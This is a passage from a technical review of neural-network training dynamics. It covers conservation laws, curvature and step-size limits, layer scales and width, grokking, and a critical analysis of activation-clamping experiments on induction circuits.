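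Larger networks have similar laws. For ReLU networks (which set negative hidden values to zero) without bias terms, *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (Medeiros, 2026) gives one law for each pair of neighbouring layers: the difference between the layers' summed squared weights stays constant. Freezing a middle layer breaks its laws with both neighbours. The difference between the two neighbours' summed squares still stays constant, because the summed squares of all unfrozen layers grow at the same rate.

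These laws are exact only under gradient flow. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, shows that each finite step of size η multiplies a² − b² by

1 − η² · (1 − ab)²

At η = 0.1 with ab near 0, the difference shrinks by about 1 per cent per step. Weight decay also shrinks it. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) leaves weight decay out of its analysis, while *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025), which covers transformers, includes it. Even an approximate law is useful in an experiment, since logging each layer's norm takes almost no compute. If the unfrozen layers end up with far larger norms than in the ordinary run, they have probably compensated for the frozen layer by increasing their scale.

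### From two numbers to two matrices

In a real linear network the layers are matrices W1 and W2, and the output is W2 · W1 · x. Under gradient flow the conserved quantity becomes a matrix as well:

W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ = constant

*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives the same law for every pair of neighbouring layers in deeper networks.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solve the two-layer case exactly under three assumptions. The inputs must be white, meaning that the input features are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The initial weights must be balanced, meaning that the conserved matrix equals a number c times the identity, so the gap between the layers is the same for every hidden unit. The hidden layer must be as wide as the smaller of the input and the output.

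Under these assumptions, the target splits into independent parts, each with its own strength s. If the initial weights also line up with these parts, each part has its own learning curve, whose shape depends on c. When c is near 0, each part follows an S-curve with exponent 2s, so the network learns stronger parts first. When |c| is very large, every part follows an exponential with the same rate, |c|.

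The two extremes are the rich and lazy regimes. Researchers often tell them apart by the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. The kernel changes substantially in the rich regime and stays nearly fixed in the lazy one. In the scalar model, the kernel is a² + b², which grows from 0.02 to 2 in the ordinary run. With b frozen, it is b², which stays constant.

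So freezing either layer of a two-layer linear network makes training exactly lazy by this measure and leaves an ordinary linear regression problem. But with b held at 0.1, the hidden value a still grows a hundredfold, so anyone who judged the regime by hidden activations would call that run rich.

Freezing can also change the order in which a network learns the parts of its target. Suppose the target has two parts with strengths 1 and 0.5, and all weights start at 0.1. In the ordinary run, the parts reach half their final size at times 2.3 and 3.9. If the second layer is frozen and the inputs are white, the speed for each part is the square of the gain that the frozen matrix applies to it, regardless of the part's strength. If both gains are 1 and the first layer starts at 0, both parts get halfway at time 0.69. If the gain is instead 0.5 for the strong part and 1 for the weak part, the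 strong part takes until 2.8 and is learned second. The gains of a random frozen matrix vary, so a new order of learning in a frozen run may only reflect the random draw. If a gain is 0, the network can't learn that part, and the frozen run no longer reaches the same final function.

The exact solution assumes a balanced start and white inputs, and Dominé and colleagues name both conditions as limits on its practical use. They also prove that a common random initialisation approaches the balanced start as networks become very wide, so white inputs are the more restrictive assumption. In a freezing experiment, once W1 has trained alone for a while, the conserved matrix is generally no longer a multiple of the identity, so the exact solution does not describe training after W2 is released.

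### Curvature and the stable step size

Real training takes finite steps, and how large they can be depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, write it out for the same scalar model. With a target of 1 it is

| | a | b |
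|---|---|---|
| a | b² | 2ab − 1 |
| b | 2ab − 1 | a² |

Freezing b deletes its row and column from the Hessian, which leaves only b². At a = b = 0.1, this removes nearly all of the curvature, because the full Hessian has 0.01 on the diagonal and −0.98 off it, where the interaction between the layers appears. The loss surface there is a saddle that slopes away very gently at first, which produces the plateau of the S-curve. With b frozen, the saddle is gone and the loss is a parabola in a.

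Near a minimum, a gradient step of size η multiplies the error along a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh, so the error grows if η exceeds 2/h. Where ab = 1, the largest curvature is a² + b², which Hofmann also writes in terms of the conserved difference as √((a² − b²)² + 4). The ordinary run ends at a = b = 1, where the largest curvature is 2, so the step size has to stay below 1. The limit is 2 with b held at 1, and 200 with b held at 0.1.

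Tuning the learning rate separately for each run can reverse the earlier ranking. With b held at 0.1 and η = 100, training finishes in a single step, which takes a from 0.1 to exactly 10. The ordinary run needs four steps to pass the halfway point even at η = 0.9, close to its limit. The frozen run, which had looked thirty times slower, is now the fastest of all. Comparing runs at a shared learning rate measures the effect of freezing under a fixed recipe. Testing whether the frozen problem is harder in itself requires a separate search for the best rate in each run. A careful experiment should report both comparisons.

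Freezing does not always allow larger steps. Removing directions can't increase the largest curvature at any given point, but a frozen run passes through different points. With b held at 3, the curvature is 9 and the step-size limit falls to 0.22. Unfreezing b can lower the limit even more. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, letting b learn again raises the curvature from 0.01 to 100, so any step size above 0.02 becomes unstable. The loss could then spike for reasons unrelated to what b computes.

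Ordinary training can also escape sharp regions in a way that the frozen run cannot. Hofmann shows that when the steps are slightly too large, the error oscillates, the oscillations shrink the difference between a² and b², and the weights drift to a flatter solution where the steps are stable again. For example, when training starts near a = 0.67 and b = 1.5 with η = 0.9, the ordinary run oscillates and then settles where the curvature is about 2.1, just under the limit of 2.2. With b frozen at 1.5, the curvature stays at 2.25, so the error grows by 2.5 per cent per step and the run diverges.

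Such effects matter in practice because networks often train close to this limit, a regime called the edge of stability. In transformers, the curvature that a freeze removes depends on the type of component frozen. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (Wang et al., 2025) estimated the average curvature per weight in GPT-2 and LLaMA models. Embeddings had by far the lowest, followed by query and key matrices, feed-forward layers, and value and output matrices, with normalisation layers far above the rest. This order appeared within the first 1,000 of 50,000 steps and persisted. Raising the learning rates of the flatter components but not the sharpest made training nearly twice as fast.

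Freezing a head's query and key matrices therefore disturbs training by a different amount than freezing its value and output matrices, regardless of the head's function. However, these estimates are averages, and the largest curvature, which limits the step size, could behave differently. They also leave out the interaction between layers, which dominated at the start of training in the scalar model. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) measured this interaction in an approximation to the Hessian and found that its share rises strongly with depth and falls slightly during training. Freezing part of a deep network may thus remove a lot of curvature that comes from interactions between layers.

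*Local properties of neural networks through the lens of layer-wise Hessians* (2025) computes the Hessian for one layer at a time, which is the curvature that remains when all other layers are frozen. A whole network's Hessian is far too large to store, but *Taming Curvature* (2026) tracks the largest curvature in models with billions of parameters, and *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) proposes a substitute measure for language models that takes less compute. Measuring curvature in both runs, just before and after a freeze or a release, would show whether the step size has become a confound.

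### Can two weights say anything about a transformer?

Nam and colleagues argue that researchers should solve layered linear models first and turn to nonlinearity only when these fail. Their best evidence comes from a task made up of many separate skills, some much more frequent than others. A linear model fitted to the learning curve of the first skill predicted the sudden appearance of the later ones in a two-layer ReLU network. Kunin and colleagues applied the idea of relative scale to a transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Such networks often fit their training examples long before they generalise to new ones, and rescaling the layers so that the earlier ones learned faster shortened this delay.

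Nam and colleagues themselves raise the objection that nobody uses linear networks in practice and that some phenomena may need nonlinear activations. The linear model already gets the direction of one effect wrong. Kunin and colleagues find that unequal layers prevent fast feature learning in linear networks but can speed it up in nonlinear ones. The scalar model also has no other component that could compensate for a frozen factor. When b is frozen, a can only grow, whereas in a transformer another head might perform the same function by a different route.

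These objections matter less when the model is used as a counterexample, because a counterexample doesn't need to resemble a transformer. If the inference "freezing this layer delayed learning, so the layer's learning drives the process" fails in a network where everything is known, it is invalid as it stands, and a transformer experiment needs extra evidence to support it. An obvious way to start gathering that evidence is to vary the frozen value.

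The model is a much weaker guide to the size of these effects, which can change with the optimiser alone. Adam largely ignores the size of a gradient, so suppose it moves every weight by exactly 0.001 per step. From the same starting weights, the product then reaches 0.5 after about 610 steps when both weights learn, 400 with b held at 1, and 4,900 with b held at 0.1. The delay from holding b at 0.1 shrinks from thirtyfold to eightfold, and the speed-up from holding b at 1 shrinks from fourfold to one and a half times.

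## Layer learning rates under different widths and initial scales

Instead of freezing a layer, a researcher can slow its training by giving it a lower learning rate. But the same learning rate, such as 0.0001, can change one layer's function a hundred times as much as another's, depending on how the code stores the weights, how large they are at the start, and how wide the network is.

### Storing the same weights at another scale

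Suppose a layer uses a weight matrix W, but the code stores a matrix V and computes W = cV whenever it needs W. If G is the gradient for W, the chain rule gives a gradient of cG for V. SGD therefore moves V by −ηcG, and W moves c times as far as V:

change in W = −η · c² · G

Adam largely ignores the size of the gradient, so it moves V by about η whatever c is, and W moves by about cη.

Suppose a single weight W = 0.5 has a gradient of 2 and the nominal learning rate is 0.001. If the code stores W directly, W moves by 0.002 under SGD and by about 0.001 under Adam. If the code instead stores V = W/c = 0.05, with c = 10, the gradient for V is 20. SGD then moves V by 0.02 and W by 0.2, while Adam moves V by about 0.001 and W by about 0.01. The two networks make the same predictions before training, but at the same nominal rate, W moves 100 times as far in the second network under SGD and 10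 times as far under Adam.

Under SGD, dividing the learning rate by 100 restores the original run, but AdamW needs three corrections. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) proves that when a stored weight is multiplied by some factor, its learning rate must be multiplied by the same factor, and ε and the weight decay coefficient must be divided by it. Here V is a tenth of W, so the learning rate falls to a tenth, and ε and the decay coefficient rise tenfold. Correcting only the learning rate makes the layer decay ten times too slowly.

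### Pairs of matrices that share a scale

Transformers contain many pairs of matrices that can be rescaled in opposite directions without changing the function the model computes. Attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction the same. The value and output matrices form another such pair.

Kim gives a minimal example of a network with output ab and target 0. The output is initially 1 in both a balanced network with a = b = 1 and an unbalanced one with a = 10 and b = 0.1. One Adam step at a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the output to 0.980 in the balanced network and 0.899 in the unbalanced one. An SGD step at the same rate also lowers the balanced network's output to 0.980, but it lowers the unbalanced network's output to 0 because b has a gradient of 10.

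To test this in language models, Kim trained a transformer with 123.8 million weights from seven random seeds. After 10,000 steps, Kim reset the optimiser and rescaled the matrix pairs, more strongly in deeper layers, which changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001. After another 5,000 steps, the rescaled models had an average perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 24.62, compared with 20.84 for unedited copies. Regularly rescaling each pair to equal norms brought the average back to 20.85, so the imbalance caused nearly all of the increase.

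These edits were deliberately large. In an unedited model with 101 million weights, the query and key norms ended within roughly 16 per cent of each other, and rebalancing them made almost no difference. But Kim also found that these norms diverge during ordinary training in Pythia 410M, by a factor of up to about 6 in deep layers. At that ratio, Adam steps of equal size change the attention scores about six times as much through the smaller matrix as through the larger one. Freezing the smaller matrix would then impede the head's learning more than freezing the larger one, even though the two matrices enter the scores symmetrically.

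### Weights followed by normalisation

If a layer's output goes straight into a normalisation step, the scale of the layer's weights has no effect on the function, because the normalisation divides it out. *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves* (2026) gives the example of the query and key matrices in models that normalise queries and keys. The input matrix of a feed-forward layer is not scale-invariant, because no normalisation directly follows it.

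For a scale-invariant matrix, L(ρW) = L(W) for every positive ρ. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) derives two consequences: the gradient is perpendicular to W, and multiplying W by ρ divides the gradient by ρ. Only the direction of W matters, and a small step turns W by an angle of about the step length divided by the norm of W. The effective learning rate is therefore

- proportional to η / ‖W‖² under SGD, where a larger norm also shrinks the gradient
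- proportional to η / ‖W‖ under Adam, where the step length hardly depends on the gradient

*Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) uses η / ‖W‖ as the effective learning rate for each block of weights in a language model. *Hyperball* cautions that the norm alone can be misleading with momentum or Adam, because their updates need not be perpendicular to W. Measuring the angle by which W turns avoids this problem.

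The effective rate also drifts during training. Under SGD, each step perpendicular to W makes W slightly longer, so the layer turns more slowly even if the nominal rate is constant. Weight decay shortens W and makes the layer turn faster. AdamW's weight decay can keep shrinking a "frozen" layer. If the layer is scale-invariant, its function doesn't change during the hold, so checking its outputs won't reveal the shrinkage. But if its norm has fallen to 37 per cent of the original, the layer will turn about 2.7 times as fast after release as it would have without the shrinkage.

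### How initial scales and layer rates set the learning regime

So far, scale has only changed a layer's speed. It can also change what kind of learning the network does. Kunin and colleagues worked this out for networks with one hidden layer, where each neuron has a vector of input weights w and an output weight a. The quantity conserved in the two-weight model carries over to each neuron:

δ = η_w · a² − η_a · ‖w‖²

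where η_w and η_a are the two layers' learning rates. Kunin and colleagues call a start with positive δ upstream, because the earlier layer then learns faster, and one with negative δ downstream.

A ReLU neuron outputs a · max(0, w · x). The direction of w determines which inputs activate the neuron. The product a‖w‖, its coefficient, determines how strongly it then contributes. For the same error signal, the two change at speeds proportional to

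coefficient: η_w · a² + η_a · ‖w‖²

direction: η_w · a / ‖w‖

The table gives the speeds for three starts with the same coefficient, 0.01, and both learning rates set to 1.

| Start | a | Norm of w | Coefficient speed | Direction speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Downstream | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

All three neurons compute the same function at the start, but the upstream neuron turns 10,000 times as fast as the downstream one. Layer learning rates can produce the same differences. For example, training the balanced neuron with η_w = 100 and η_a = 0.01 gives exactly the speeds in the upstream row. Under gradient flow, changing a layer's learning rate is equivalent to changing the scale at which the code stores that layer's weights, so a report of layer learning rates is incomplete without the initial scales.

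This imbalance affects linear and nonlinear networks differently. In a linear network, every hidden neuron responds to every input. With a strongly upstream start, w turns quickly, but the large and nearly constant a² dominates the neural tangent kernel, so the kernel hardly changes and learning is lazy. In a ReLU network with the same start, turning w changes which inputs activate the neuron, so the kernel changes and learning is rich, even though the weights move little. With a strongly downstream start, the directions of w stay almost fixed and the ReLU network only reweights the features it started with. If those are too few to fit the data, feature learning follows after a delay that grows with the size of δ.

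Kunin and colleagues tested this by training networks of 50 ReLU neurons to imitate a network of three, using 1,000 examples with 100 input dimensions. They varied the overall scale and δ separately and averaged over 16 seeds. Test loss was lowest with a small overall scale and an upstream start. In a small image classifier, changing the first layer's initial scale changed how closely its filters resembled edge detectors, while accuracy stayed comparable. A researcher counting edge detectors could therefore have mistaken an effect of the initial scale for a requirement of the task.

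In the modular-arithmetic experiment, Kunin and colleagues studied grokking, the delayed generalisation mentioned earlier, in a one-layer transformer. They divided the initial token and position embeddings, which make up less than 6 per cent of the weights, by a factor α of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10. They combined each α with five output scales, ran each combination from five random starts for up to 30,000 steps, and recorded when accuracy on new examples reached 99 per cent. Smaller initial embeddings shortened the delay significantly, and the network generalised fastest from an unbalanced start in the rich regime.

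This shows that changing the scale of a small part of a transformer can shift when it generalises, but faster learning in the first layer may not be the only reason smaller embeddings have this effect. The embeddings also add directly to the residual stream, so shrinking them probably reduces their share of it and changes the initial function somewhat.

### Later work on scale and specialisation

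The effect of a smaller initial scale depends on which component receives it. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained one-layer models on sequences whose next token depended on three groups of earlier positions. All the heads first attended to the most informative group, then specialised one after another. In a simplified version of the model, smaller initial attention matrices slowed this process, the opposite of what smaller embeddings did for modular arithmetic. When the attention matrices started at exactly zero, the heads were identical and learned only the first pattern. If a researcher freezes or resets some heads at a smaller scale than others, the difference in scale alone could change when the heads specialise.

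*Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) reports that test accuracy on four tasks varied with the ratio between the learning rates of the embeddings and the first layer's weights. Its analysis also predicts that larger initial embeddings converge more slowly. Both results fit those of Kunin and colleagues.

Scale can even determine which component ends up performing a function. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, starts eight neurons with the same direction and a coefficient of 1/8 each, and trains them to reproduce a single feature. If all eight have the same imbalance between input and output weights, they share the feature equally. If one has a strongly upstream imbalance and the other seven a strongly downstream one, that one neuron learns the whole feature and the others' coefficients go to zero. The two networks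 compute the same function both before and after training.

With Wang's illustrative imbalance, a² − ‖w‖² = ±32, the favoured neuron initially turns about 65,000 times as fast as the others. As it fits the target, the error shrinks, leaving the slower neurons almost nothing to learn from. In a second experiment, eight neurons with different starting directions learned two features. In all 20 paired runs, moving the upstream scales from neurons 1 and 4 to neurons 2 and 3 also moved the features to neurons 2 and 3.

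These imbalances are far larger than ordinary initialisation produces, and the proof covers small ReLU networks, not attention heads. The result is still a clear counterexample to a common inference about hosting. Inspecting the finished network would correctly identify the neuron that carries the feature, but that neuron carries it only because its weights learned faster, not because it started with a better feature or a special position in the architecture.

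### Grokking as a move from lazy to rich learning

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a grokking network first fits its training examples using its initial features, and only later changes those features and finds a solution that generalises. The first phase is lazy learning, which can result from greater width, larger initial weights, a larger output scale or smaller target values.

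Kumar and colleagues' main example is a two-layer network that learns a quadratic function of D inputs. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to generalise, whereas one that adapts its features needs on the order of D. When the number of examples is between these, the network can memorise first and generalise later. Multiplying the output by a larger factor lengthened the delay, and a small factor removed it. Reducing this factor also made grokking gradually disappear in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. They also found grokking without weight decay and with growing weights, which rules out shrinking weights as a general explanation.

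The output layer in their main example is frozen at 1 throughout, so grokking doesn't require that layer to learn, at least in this network. The output scale still controls how long the delay lasts.

The lazy-to-rich account is probably right for this example, but it may not explain every case. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) reports that grokking persisted after careful tuning of the initial scale. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) lists several rival accounts, including competition between memorising circuits and more efficient ones. It also summarises a result that, for networks with a large initial scale and weak weight decay λ, the delay is proportional to (1/λ) times the logarithm of the initial scale. Halving the decay would then double the delay without targeting any particular component.

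The transformer evidence also has a problem with learning rates. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) argues that with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, the usual way of varying the output scale confounds the effects of scale and learning rate. Kunin and colleagues, for example, multiplied the output by τ and divided the learning rate by τ². Under SGD with a squared loss, this keeps the output's initial speed constant. Under Adam, multiplying the output by τ changes its speed only by a factor of τ, so dividing the learning rate by τ² overcorrects. Across their range of scales, from 0.5 to 1.5, a network trained with Adam would learn three times as fast at the lowest scale as at the highest. Their comparison of embedding sizes at a single output scale avoids this confound.

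### Why width matters

Width affects a frozen layer's apparent importance in a similar way. Consider a network with one input, n hidden neurons and the output

f = (1/√n) · (v1·u1 + v2·u2 + ... + vn·un) · x

where the u's are the first layer's weights and the v's are the second layer's. Let x = 1, let every weight be 1 or −1, and let half of the products be positive, so that f starts at 0. Suppose that the learning rate times the error is 1.

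One SGD step changes each u by v/√n. That changes the feature, the neuron's value u·x, by 0.1 at width 100 and by 0.01 at width 10,000. But each small change has the same sign as the neuron's output weight, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. Together they move the output by

(1/√n) · n · (1/√n) = 1

at any width. The second layer contributes another 1. Freezing the first layer thus halves the initial speed of learning even in an extremely wide network whose features hardly move. The slowdown is real, but it's not evidence that the first layer was learning a feature.

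The maximal-update parametrisation (μP) uses different scale factors so that features still change during training in larger networks. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) states its three requirements. The inputs to the activation functions must keep a stable size at initialisation, and the output and the features must keep a stable size during training. In the example, replacing 1/√n with 1/n and multiplying both learning rates by n meets these requirements, as in a small model in *Unified Dynamics of Training, Learning, and Inference in Neural Networks* (2026).

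| Output scale | Width | Change in each feature | Change in output from the first layer | Growth of the kernel after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1% |
| 1/√n | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1/n, rates times n | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1/n, rates times n | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

At the first step, freezing the first layer has the same effect on the output in all four rows, but the effects differ after that. With the 1/√n scale, the full network's kernel stays about twice as large as the frozen network's. With the maximal-update scale, it is already four times as large after one step because the features have grown, so the effect of freezing the layer now includes the loss of feature learning.

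Ordinary networks fall between these cases. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that the standard parametrisation becomes lazy at infinite width if the steps are small enough, but that practical networks have finite width and usually take larger steps. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) defines laziness for one layer with respect to a chosen subset of the earlier weights, so a network can learn features overall while one component contributes only lazily.

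With Adam, a fixed nominal learning rate can have the opposite effect in a hidden layer. Each neuron there adds up n inputs, so n aligned weight changes of size η can move its value by an amount proportional to nη. Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 multiplies this movement by 16. A layer trained at a tenth of the usual rate in the wide network could still move its features 1.6 times as far per step as the same layer trained at the full rate in the narrow one. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes how the maximal-update parametrisation prevents this by dividing the hidden layers' rates by the width.

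### Mistaking a change of regime for a circuit

Suppose a researcher trains a transformer on modular addition and freezes the embeddings at their random initial values. The network generalises 10,000 steps later than one with all its layers trained. The researcher concludes that the generalising circuit depends on trained embeddings.

That could be true, but freezing the embeddings may also have kept the whole network in the lazy regime for longer, and anything else that did so would have delayed generalisation too. To distinguish these explanations, one could train a third network with nothing frozen and raise its output scale, adjusting the learning rate for the optimiser in use, until its later layers change their features as slowly as those of the frozen run. If this network generalises as late as the frozen one, the change of regime is enough to explain the delay. If it generalises much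 sooner, the embeddings' own learning probably contributes something more specific.

The baseline can also confound a freezing experiment. Nam and colleagues point out that when two layers are very unbalanced, the heavier one stays nearly fixed in ordinary training. Freezing it therefore changes little, as in the two-weight model with b held at 3.

### Controls for scale and width

The easiest control is to report how far each component moves as well as its learning rate. This means logging the size of each component's update relative to the size of its weights, the angle by which any scale-invariant weights turn, and how far the component's outputs move on a stored batch of inputs. In upstream ReLU networks, small weight changes can greatly change which neurons are active, so a rich network could look lazy if judged by weight movement alone.

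Rescaling a network's weights without changing its function tests whether a result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does this for neighbouring ReLU layers, with factors of 1/2 and 2. The initial function and the set of active neurons stay the same, and the comparison uses ten paired seeds. In a transformer, a researcher can rescale query–key and value–output pairs in the same way. The method doesn't work for feed-forward layers with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, because rescaling them changes the function, as Kim notes. If freezing a query matrix delays a circuit in the original network but not in the rescaled one, the delay depends on the relative scale of the query and key matrices.

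Initial scales also need to match across the components being compared. When a researcher freezes head 3 in one run and head 5 in another, the two heads' matrices should start with the same norms, and so should any replacement weights.

Repeating the experiment at several widths, under both the standard and the maximal-update parametrisation, shows whether the result depends on the regime. If a delay appears only in wide networks under the standard parametrisation whose features barely change, it is weak evidence about feature learning. It is better evidence if it persists at every width under the maximal-update parametrisation, because width can't be what makes the features change less there.

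The remaining learning rates need retuning at each width and for each frozen component. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that, in linear networks, the best rate approaches a nonzero constant as width grows under the maximal-update parametrisation but shifts towards zero under the standard one. Under the standard parametrisation, an experiment that used one rate for all widths would therefore compare well-tuned narrow networks with badly tuned wide ones. Researchers should also tune for the outcome the experiment measures. In *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers* (2026), equal layer rates in wide linear networks were worse than unequal ones after the first update but locally optimal after the second, so the best division of rates depends on when the researcher measures the outcome.

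Three widths, two parametrisations, five learning rates and five seeds, each with and without freezing, add up to 300 runs. At seven minutes per run, the training time of the small induction-head model from Singh and colleagues, the full grid would take 35 hours, or somewhat longer given the wider networks. Such a grid is impractical for a large language model, but logging how far the weights move takes little compute, and even one rescaled copy of the frozen run can show that a result depends on scale.

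## Clamping the steps of an induction circuit

Results from frozen or slowed layers depend on how the code scales and stores their weights. Singh and colleagues avoid part of this problem by clamping activations instead, so that a chosen step of the induction circuit works perfectly from the start of training. If the network then learns much faster, the natural conclusion is that the lack of this step had been slowing the others. They chose not to fix weights because first-layer weights from differently initialised networks gave very different loss curves.

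### The labelling task

Each training sequence has the form A 0 B 1 A, with two labelled examples followed by a query. The letters stand for images of handwritten characters, which a fixed image-recognition network turns into vectors, and the digits stand for labels. The standard dataset has 50 characters and five labels. Each character's label changes at random between sequences, so the network being trained can't memorise it and has to find the query's label in the sequence.

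The transformer has two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers. Singh and colleagues train it with Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.00001 and compute the loss only on the final prediction. There are 78,400 different training sequences. The trained network labels characters it has never seen and handles pairs of labels that never occurred together in training, so it has learned a general method. In the main clamping runs, only Head 3 is active in the second layer. It is the strongest induction head, and a network with only this head in its second layer still goes through a phase change.

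### Five steps and five clamps

Singh and colleagues divide the circuit's work into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends from each label to the character before it.
2. The same head copies that character into the residual stream at the label's position.
3. The second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream. This is called routing.
4. The second-layer head matches its query to the keys and attends to the correct label.
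5. The second-layer head copies that label to the output.

The match operation consists of steps 1, 2 and 4 plus the routing of queries and keys. The copy operation consists of step 5 plus the routing of values. The clamps are:

- Previous-token pattern: one first-layer head attends to the preceding token with weight 1 at every position. What it copies from there still has to be learned.
- Whole first layer: the network runs twice on each sequence. In the first pass, the second layer receives A A 0 B A instead of A 0 B 1 A, so each label's position holds the character before it. The second-layer head computes its attention weights from this input. In the second pass, it applies those weights to the original sequence.
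- Match operation: the second-layer head puts weight 1 on the correct label and 0 on everything else.
- Copy operation: the second-layer head's attention scores for the two labels in the sequence become the network's output scores for those labels. Every other label gets a score of −1,000,000,000, which makes its probability practically zero.
- First layer and copy operation: this combines two of the clamps above.

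| Clamped | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five steps | Phase change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| One previous-token pattern | Steps 2 to 5 | Phase change with a similar profile |
| Whole first layer | Steps 3 to 5 | Sharper phase change, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copy operation | Match operation | Short plateau, then a phase change of about 50,000 iterations |
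| Match operation | Copy operation | Smooth exponential |
| First layer and copy operation | Query and key routing, step 4 | Close to exponential |

The iterations are probably sequences rather than optimiser steps, because a standard run processes a million sequences in batches of 32, which is only about 31,000 steps.

### The three-vector model

To interpret these curves, Singh and colleagues use a toy model with three vectors a, b and c, which have to reproduce the product of three target vectors a\*, b\* and c\*:

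L = ½ · Σ (a\*ᵢ b\*ⱼ c\*ₖ − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

where the sum runs over all i, j and k. With nothing clamped, the loss stays on a plateau and then drops. With c clamped at its target, learning is faster but still shows a phase change. With both b and c clamped, the loss falls exponentially.

The effect is easy to calculate if each vector is a single number that starts at 0.1 and has a target of 1. Under gradient flow, the product abc reaches half its target at time 9.1 when all three numbers learn. Clamping c at 1 leaves the two-weight network ab, which reaches half its target at time 2.3, and clamping b at 1 as well reduces this to 0.59. Singh and colleagues prove that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle. Near it, a suitable move of size ε lowers the loss by an amount proportional to ε³, compared with ε² for two vectors. The plateau therefore gets longer with every additional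 factor.

Singh and colleagues then look for parts of the real circuit that behave like a, b and c. The network learns copying smoothly when matching is perfect, so they treat copying as one subcircuit. It learns step 4 and its routing almost smoothly when the first layer and copying are perfect, so they treat these as a second. But learning the match operation as a whole still involves a plateau, which suggests that the operation also contains a first-layer subcircuit, made up of steps 1 and 2. They conclude that the phase change comes primarily from the interaction of these three subcircuits.

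### Other explanations for the curves

The smooth curves are weaker evidence than they look. In the one-number version of the toy model, clamping b and c at 0.1 instead of 1 still gives an exponential, although the product then takes about 6,900 units of time to get halfway. Freezing b at any nonzero value in the two-weight network also gave an exponential. A smooth curve suggests that the remaining part doesn't depend on anything else forming first, but this doesn't make it a natural unit of the circuit.

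A smooth curve doesn't show that only one factor is learning. Under the match clamp, the label embeddings, the first layer, the value and output matrices and the final output layer all keep training, and the prediction depends on products of several of them. Such a product causes a plateau only if enough of its factors start small. For example, if the weights of the two-weight network f = ab start at 0.1 and 1 and both train, the curve is steepest at the start.

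Singh and colleagues also clamped one second-layer head's attention at different strengths, leaving the other heads active. Strength is the attention weight on the correct label minus the weight on the wrong one. At strength 1, the loss fell exponentially. As they lowered the strength to 0, the curve gradually changed to a slower exponential and then to the usual phase change. This is good evidence that access to the matching information makes learning smooth. At strength −1, however, the head attended only to the wrong label, and the curve was exponential again. The network had learned to copy both labels from the sequence and subtract the wrong one. So a clamp can produce a smooth curve while leading the network to a circuit it wouldn't normally build.

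Some clamps also make the task easier in ways unrelated to the step they supply. In the ordinary network, each label's position holds the sum of the label and the character copied from the previous position, and the second-layer head has to learn to tell them apart. The first-layer clamp presents them in separate passes. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a phase change in an easier task is even stronger evidence that the remaining steps interact. That is right, but the fall from 200,000 to 75,000 iterations could come partly from the separation. A useful control would separate the two vectors but leave the first layer to learn. Olsson and colleagues' blended keys also supplied the previous-token step and made the ability appear earlier, but they don't rule out this explanation, because they too keep the copied information out of the values.

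The copy clamp makes the task easier by excluding the three labels that aren't in the sequence. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over all five labels has a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61. The clamp leaves only two possible labels, so the loss starts near ln 2, or about 0.69, where the ordinary run plateaus. One could measure this effect by excluding the same three labels without clamping anything else.

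None of the five clamps leaves only the first layer to learn, so the claim that steps 1 and 2 form a single smooth subcircuit is untested. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) gives a reason to test it, because it studies a phase transition in a single attention layer whose only task is to copy the previous token. However, its theory is Bayesian and doesn't follow a training run step by step.

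### More characters and more labels

Singh and colleagues have a second argument for separate subcircuits. Increasing either the number of characters or the number of labels delayed the phase change. When only matching was left to learn, more characters slowed it down but more labels didn't. When only copying was left, the opposite was true. When they clamped just the first layer, both changes slowed learning, which hid this difference.

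Half of this pattern follows from how the clamps work. With the first layer and copying clamped, the loss depends only on how well the query character matches the two example characters, so the number of labels can't matter. With matching clamped, the head always attends to the right label, and the characters can at most interfere. The informative results are that more characters slow matching and more labels slow copying. They support the explanation of the delays, but they don't show that matching and copying develop independently in an ordinary run.

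The main clamping results held across five random initialisations. The effect of the number of labels was a little less consistent, because ordinary training with 15 labels was sometimes as fast as with 10.

### Clamping compared with checkpoint measures

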